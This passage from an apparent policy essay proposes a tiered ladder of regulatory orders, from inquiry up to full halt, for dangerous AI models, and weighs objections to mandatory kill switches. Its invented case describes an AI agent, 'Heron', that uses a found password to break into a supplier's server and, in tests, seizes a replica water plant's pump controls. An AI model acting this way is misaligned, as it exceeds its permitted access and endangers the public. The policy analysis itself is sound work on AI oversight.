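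Banking regulators can also check their thresholds against past failures. GAO examined whether capital was the right measure by looking at banks that had failed, and found that poor loans and a shortage of ready cash predicted failure well. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. Drafters of an AI ladder can't know in advance which kinds of evidence will lag behind the danger, so they should use several.

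The 2009 phases show the risk of basing tiers on spread rather than danger. If an AI behaviour moved up a tier whenever it appeared at more companies, a harmless trick for passing coding tests could reach the top tier within weeks, while a very dangerous model at one laboratory stayed in the bottom tier.

### An illustrative ladder

The tiers below are only an illustration. No bill contains them, and their time limits are guesses that a legislature would have to examine. "Mass harm" means harm on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. An "escape" means a system acted without permission on people or computers outside its assigned job or test.

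| Tier | Evidence that qualifies | Strongest order | Longest duration | What moves the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inquiry | A specific warning, a test score above an agreed threshold, one escape, or unauthorised access to model weights | Keep records, answer questions within 24 hours, and repeat tests with outsiders present | 7 days | Up if the records support the danger or the developer withholds them. It ends if there is an innocent explanation |
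| 2. Narrow restriction | A second escape within 30 days, an escape that lasted over 24 hours, confirmed copying of weights, a developer's signed warning about its own model, or a specific warning of harm too close for an inquiry | Block one capability, connection, group of accounts or test set-up. After a theft, secure the weights and search for the copy | 14 days, but 48 hours for an unsupported warning | Up if evidence of mass harm appears. Down once the developer has closed the gap |
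| 3. Suspension | An outside test showing that the model, as people can now use it, adds materially to the risk of mass harm, or a serious incident that others could repeat | Suspend the model, with a return to an earlier version where that is safe | 14 days | Up if a second, independent kind of evidence agrees. Down if a repaired model passes the same test |
| 4. Full halt | Two independent kinds of evidence of mass harm, or serious harm that is continuing and that the developer can't stop | Stop all use, including training and internal use | 45 days, renewable on new evidence | Down when either kind of evidence no longer holds |

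All five candidate triggers appear in the tiers, but not all of them can reach the top tier. A theft alone never goes beyond tier 2, because halting the developer's copy would not stop the thief's. An unsupported warning can lead to at most a 48-hour restriction. A developer's own test result starts at tier 1 and reaches tier 3 only if outsiders get a similar result, so a company that tests honestly does not immediately lose its product.

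### One case, day by day

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent called Heron, which thousands of businesses use to maintain their software. Everything in this case is invented.

**On day 1**, a security firm tells the regulator that Heron, while working for one of the firm's clients, found a password and used it to log in to a supplier's server. This is one escape, so the case enters tier 1. The regulator orders the developer to keep its logs and explain the incident within 24 hours.

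**Day 2.** The developer replies that the client had set Heron up badly and says it has fixed the problem. The logs support this account. Outside testers begin work anyway.

On day 5, Heron escapes again, this time at another company, where the set-up was correct. A second escape within 30 days moves the case to tier 2. The regulator limits Heron to an approved list of network addresses but otherwise leaves it available to customers.

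On day 7, the outside testers put Heron, with its normal safeguards on, into a replica of a water company's network and ask it to do routine maintenance. In three of 40 runs, it takes over the pump controls. Experts judge that doing this at a real plant could poison thousands of people, so the case goes to tier 3. The regulator suspends Heron for 14 days, and most customers return to the previous version, which the testers have also checked.

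On day 12, a second team tests Heron in a different replica and sees no takeover in 60 runs. Heron's true takeover rate in that replica could still be as high as about 5%, so the result doesn't clear it. The result also doesn't add a second piece of evidence against Heron, so the case stays out of tier 4.

**Day 16.** The developer has stopped Heron from using passwords it finds. The first team repeats its test 300 times without a takeover, which puts the upper limit on the takeover rate at about 1%. The case drops to tier 2, and Heron returns to service with the approved list still in force.

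**Day 30.** An automated version of the test has now run 30,000 times without a takeover. The last restriction lapses.

If the network restriction costs $2 million a day and a suspension costs $50 million a day, the whole episode costs about $480 million. Suspending Heron on the first day would have cost about $780 million. The tiered response therefore saved about $300 million, but it left Heron running without any restriction for four days after the first report. If Heron had reached a real water company on day 4, the regulator would have had to explain why it had only asked for logs.

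The Kill Switch Act might have allowed a shutdown on the first day if officials could show that Heron was pursuing an unintended goal. Such an order would have had no end date. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would probably have had no grounds to act until about day 7.

### Automatic steps and official discretion

Officials may be slow to act on a tier that has already been reached, because waiting for the next one will bring stronger evidence and make the decision safer. Bank regulators were slow to act even though they had tiered triggers. More than 80% of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year before failing. GAO found that in many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the law forced them to.

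Making every step automatic would prevent that kind of delay, but no one could then stop a badly chosen trigger from causing harm. The 2009 vaccine contracts had this problem because governments had tied a very expensive step to a label that did not measure severity.

Banking law takes a better approach, reducing the regulator's discretion by degrees. For AI, the orders in tier 1 could be automatic, since producing logs is a small burden on a company. In tier 2, the regulator could be required to impose a restriction unless it explained in writing why none was needed. In tiers 3 and 4, the regulator would still use its judgment, and could still be wrong, but it would have to decide whether to issue an order by a deadline, perhaps 48 hours.

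### Results just below the line

A developer that knows the threshold can also aim just below it. If tier 1 begins when a model breaks into 20 of 50 practice networks, a developer whose model has broken into 19 has good reason to stop improving its test methods. Banks do something similar when they delay admitting that a loan has gone bad because the loss would reduce their capital.

The FDIC can place a bank one category lower than its figures warrant. It can do so after a hearing if the bank is in an unsafe condition, or if the bank gets a poor rating in an area such as management and doesn't correct the problem. It can't use this power to put a bank in the lowest category, which normally leads to closure.

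An AI regulator could have the same power. If a developer switched off its monitors, refused outside testers or repeatedly scored 19, the regulator could move the case up one tier, but never into tier 4. The limit is important because bad conduct makes it more likely that a model is dangerous but doesn't show that it is. The threshold would also matter less if a warning, an escape or an outsider's test could bring the same case into tier 1.

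### Fast events and frequent small orders

Some emergencies move too quickly for a government to go through the tiers one at a time. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and regulators closed it the next morning. An AI system attacking thousands of companies at once could cause damage just as fast.

The nuclear rule deals with this as long as a statute includes it. If a model is already shutting down hospitals and its developer can't stop it, the case starts in tier 4, with no inquiry required first. The rule on imminent events helps too, although officials could abuse it by calling everything imminent. Requiring them to name the evidence and the expected time of the harm would make that harder. If that time passed without the harm occurring, they would have to move the case back down or produce new evidence.

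Under NEI's guidance, two Alerts don't add up to a Site Area Emergency. That is sensible for unrelated faults, and an AI ladder likewise should not combine a stolen password at one company with a high test score at another. But two independent findings about the same danger should count together, because each makes the other more believable.

Officials might instead use the low tiers constantly because they are easy to use. If a regulator opened 500 inquiries a year and each took a developer's engineers 100 hours, the inquiries would take 50,000 hours, much of it from the people who fix safety problems. The fall in nuclear declarations suggests that a regulator can correct this by studying its false alarms and rewriting the thresholds. Publishing the number of orders at each tier, and how many turned out to be mistaken, would show when the thresholds needed rewriting. A company that had received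 three mistaken inquiries in a year could also have the right to demand a review of the threshold that caused them.

### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Bank regulation shows how long revising triggers can take without a timetable. GAO found in 1991 that capital lagged behind a bank's real problems. Regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2013, but by June 2015 they were still considering whether to add triggers based on measures other than capital. In 2024 GAO was again urging Congress to consider requiring such triggers.

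Legislators writing AI rules don't have that long. At the pace METR measured in November, a fixed threshold that only one model could reach in January might apply to every new model by December.

A statute could require the regulator to review each threshold every six months, with the old one staying in force until it was replaced. The regulator could also review a threshold immediately after any escape or serious incident that the tiers had failed to catch. Some thresholds could update automatically. For instance, tier 1 could begin when a model scored well above the best publicly downloadable model, a baseline that would rise whenever somebody published a better one. But a purely relative threshold would miss a danger shared by all the leading models, so some fixed thresholds would be needed too.

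Developers will complain that changes to the thresholds bring back the uncertainty they faced in June. Giving them 60 days' notice of each change, except in an emergency, would help.

### Whether an off switch is a security weakness

Every tier above the first depends on a developer being able to slow or stop its model, and some security specialists object to making that ability compulsory. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) calls a mandatory kill switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. He compares it with the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while still letting the government decrypt them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within a year.

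O'Grady admits that the comparison has limits, because the danger with a kill switch is that a service goes offline, not that secrets are exposed, as with the Clipper Chip. He still thinks a kill switch is dangerous, because banks, power grids and water systems are starting to rely on AI agents, and an attacker who got hold of the switch could stop them all at once.

For models that run on the developer's own servers, the objection is weaker than it sounds. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government sends an order and the company operates the switch. The Act doesn't give officials a key or a connection to the company's systems. Developers can already turn their models off. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though no law required it to have a switch, so an attacker with enough access to a developer's servers can presumably do the same today.

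The objection is much stronger for copies that run on a customer's own machines. To stop those, the developer would need a remote connection to every customer, which would give attackers a new way in. The bill mainly concerns systems that companies offer through hosted services, but it also covers any "similar mechanism". The drafters should state that it does not require remote control over copies held by customers.

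Even a switch on the developer's own servers needs protection, particularly against forged orders. The developer could confirm each order through a second channel and require two employees to carry it out. The bill requires the Secretary to consider whether graduated measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, and a hospital or power company could prepare a backup in advance. Tiers also help if most orders block only one capability or one group of accounts, because staff can use separate controls for those orders. An attacker who captured one of those controls could do far less damage than one who captured the main switch.

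O'Grady also asks why a foreign government would run American AI agents if Washington can have them turned off. Foreign governments have known since June that it can. Published tiers, with time limits and a condition for each order, would probably worry them less than an export rule that officials can interpret to suit the case.
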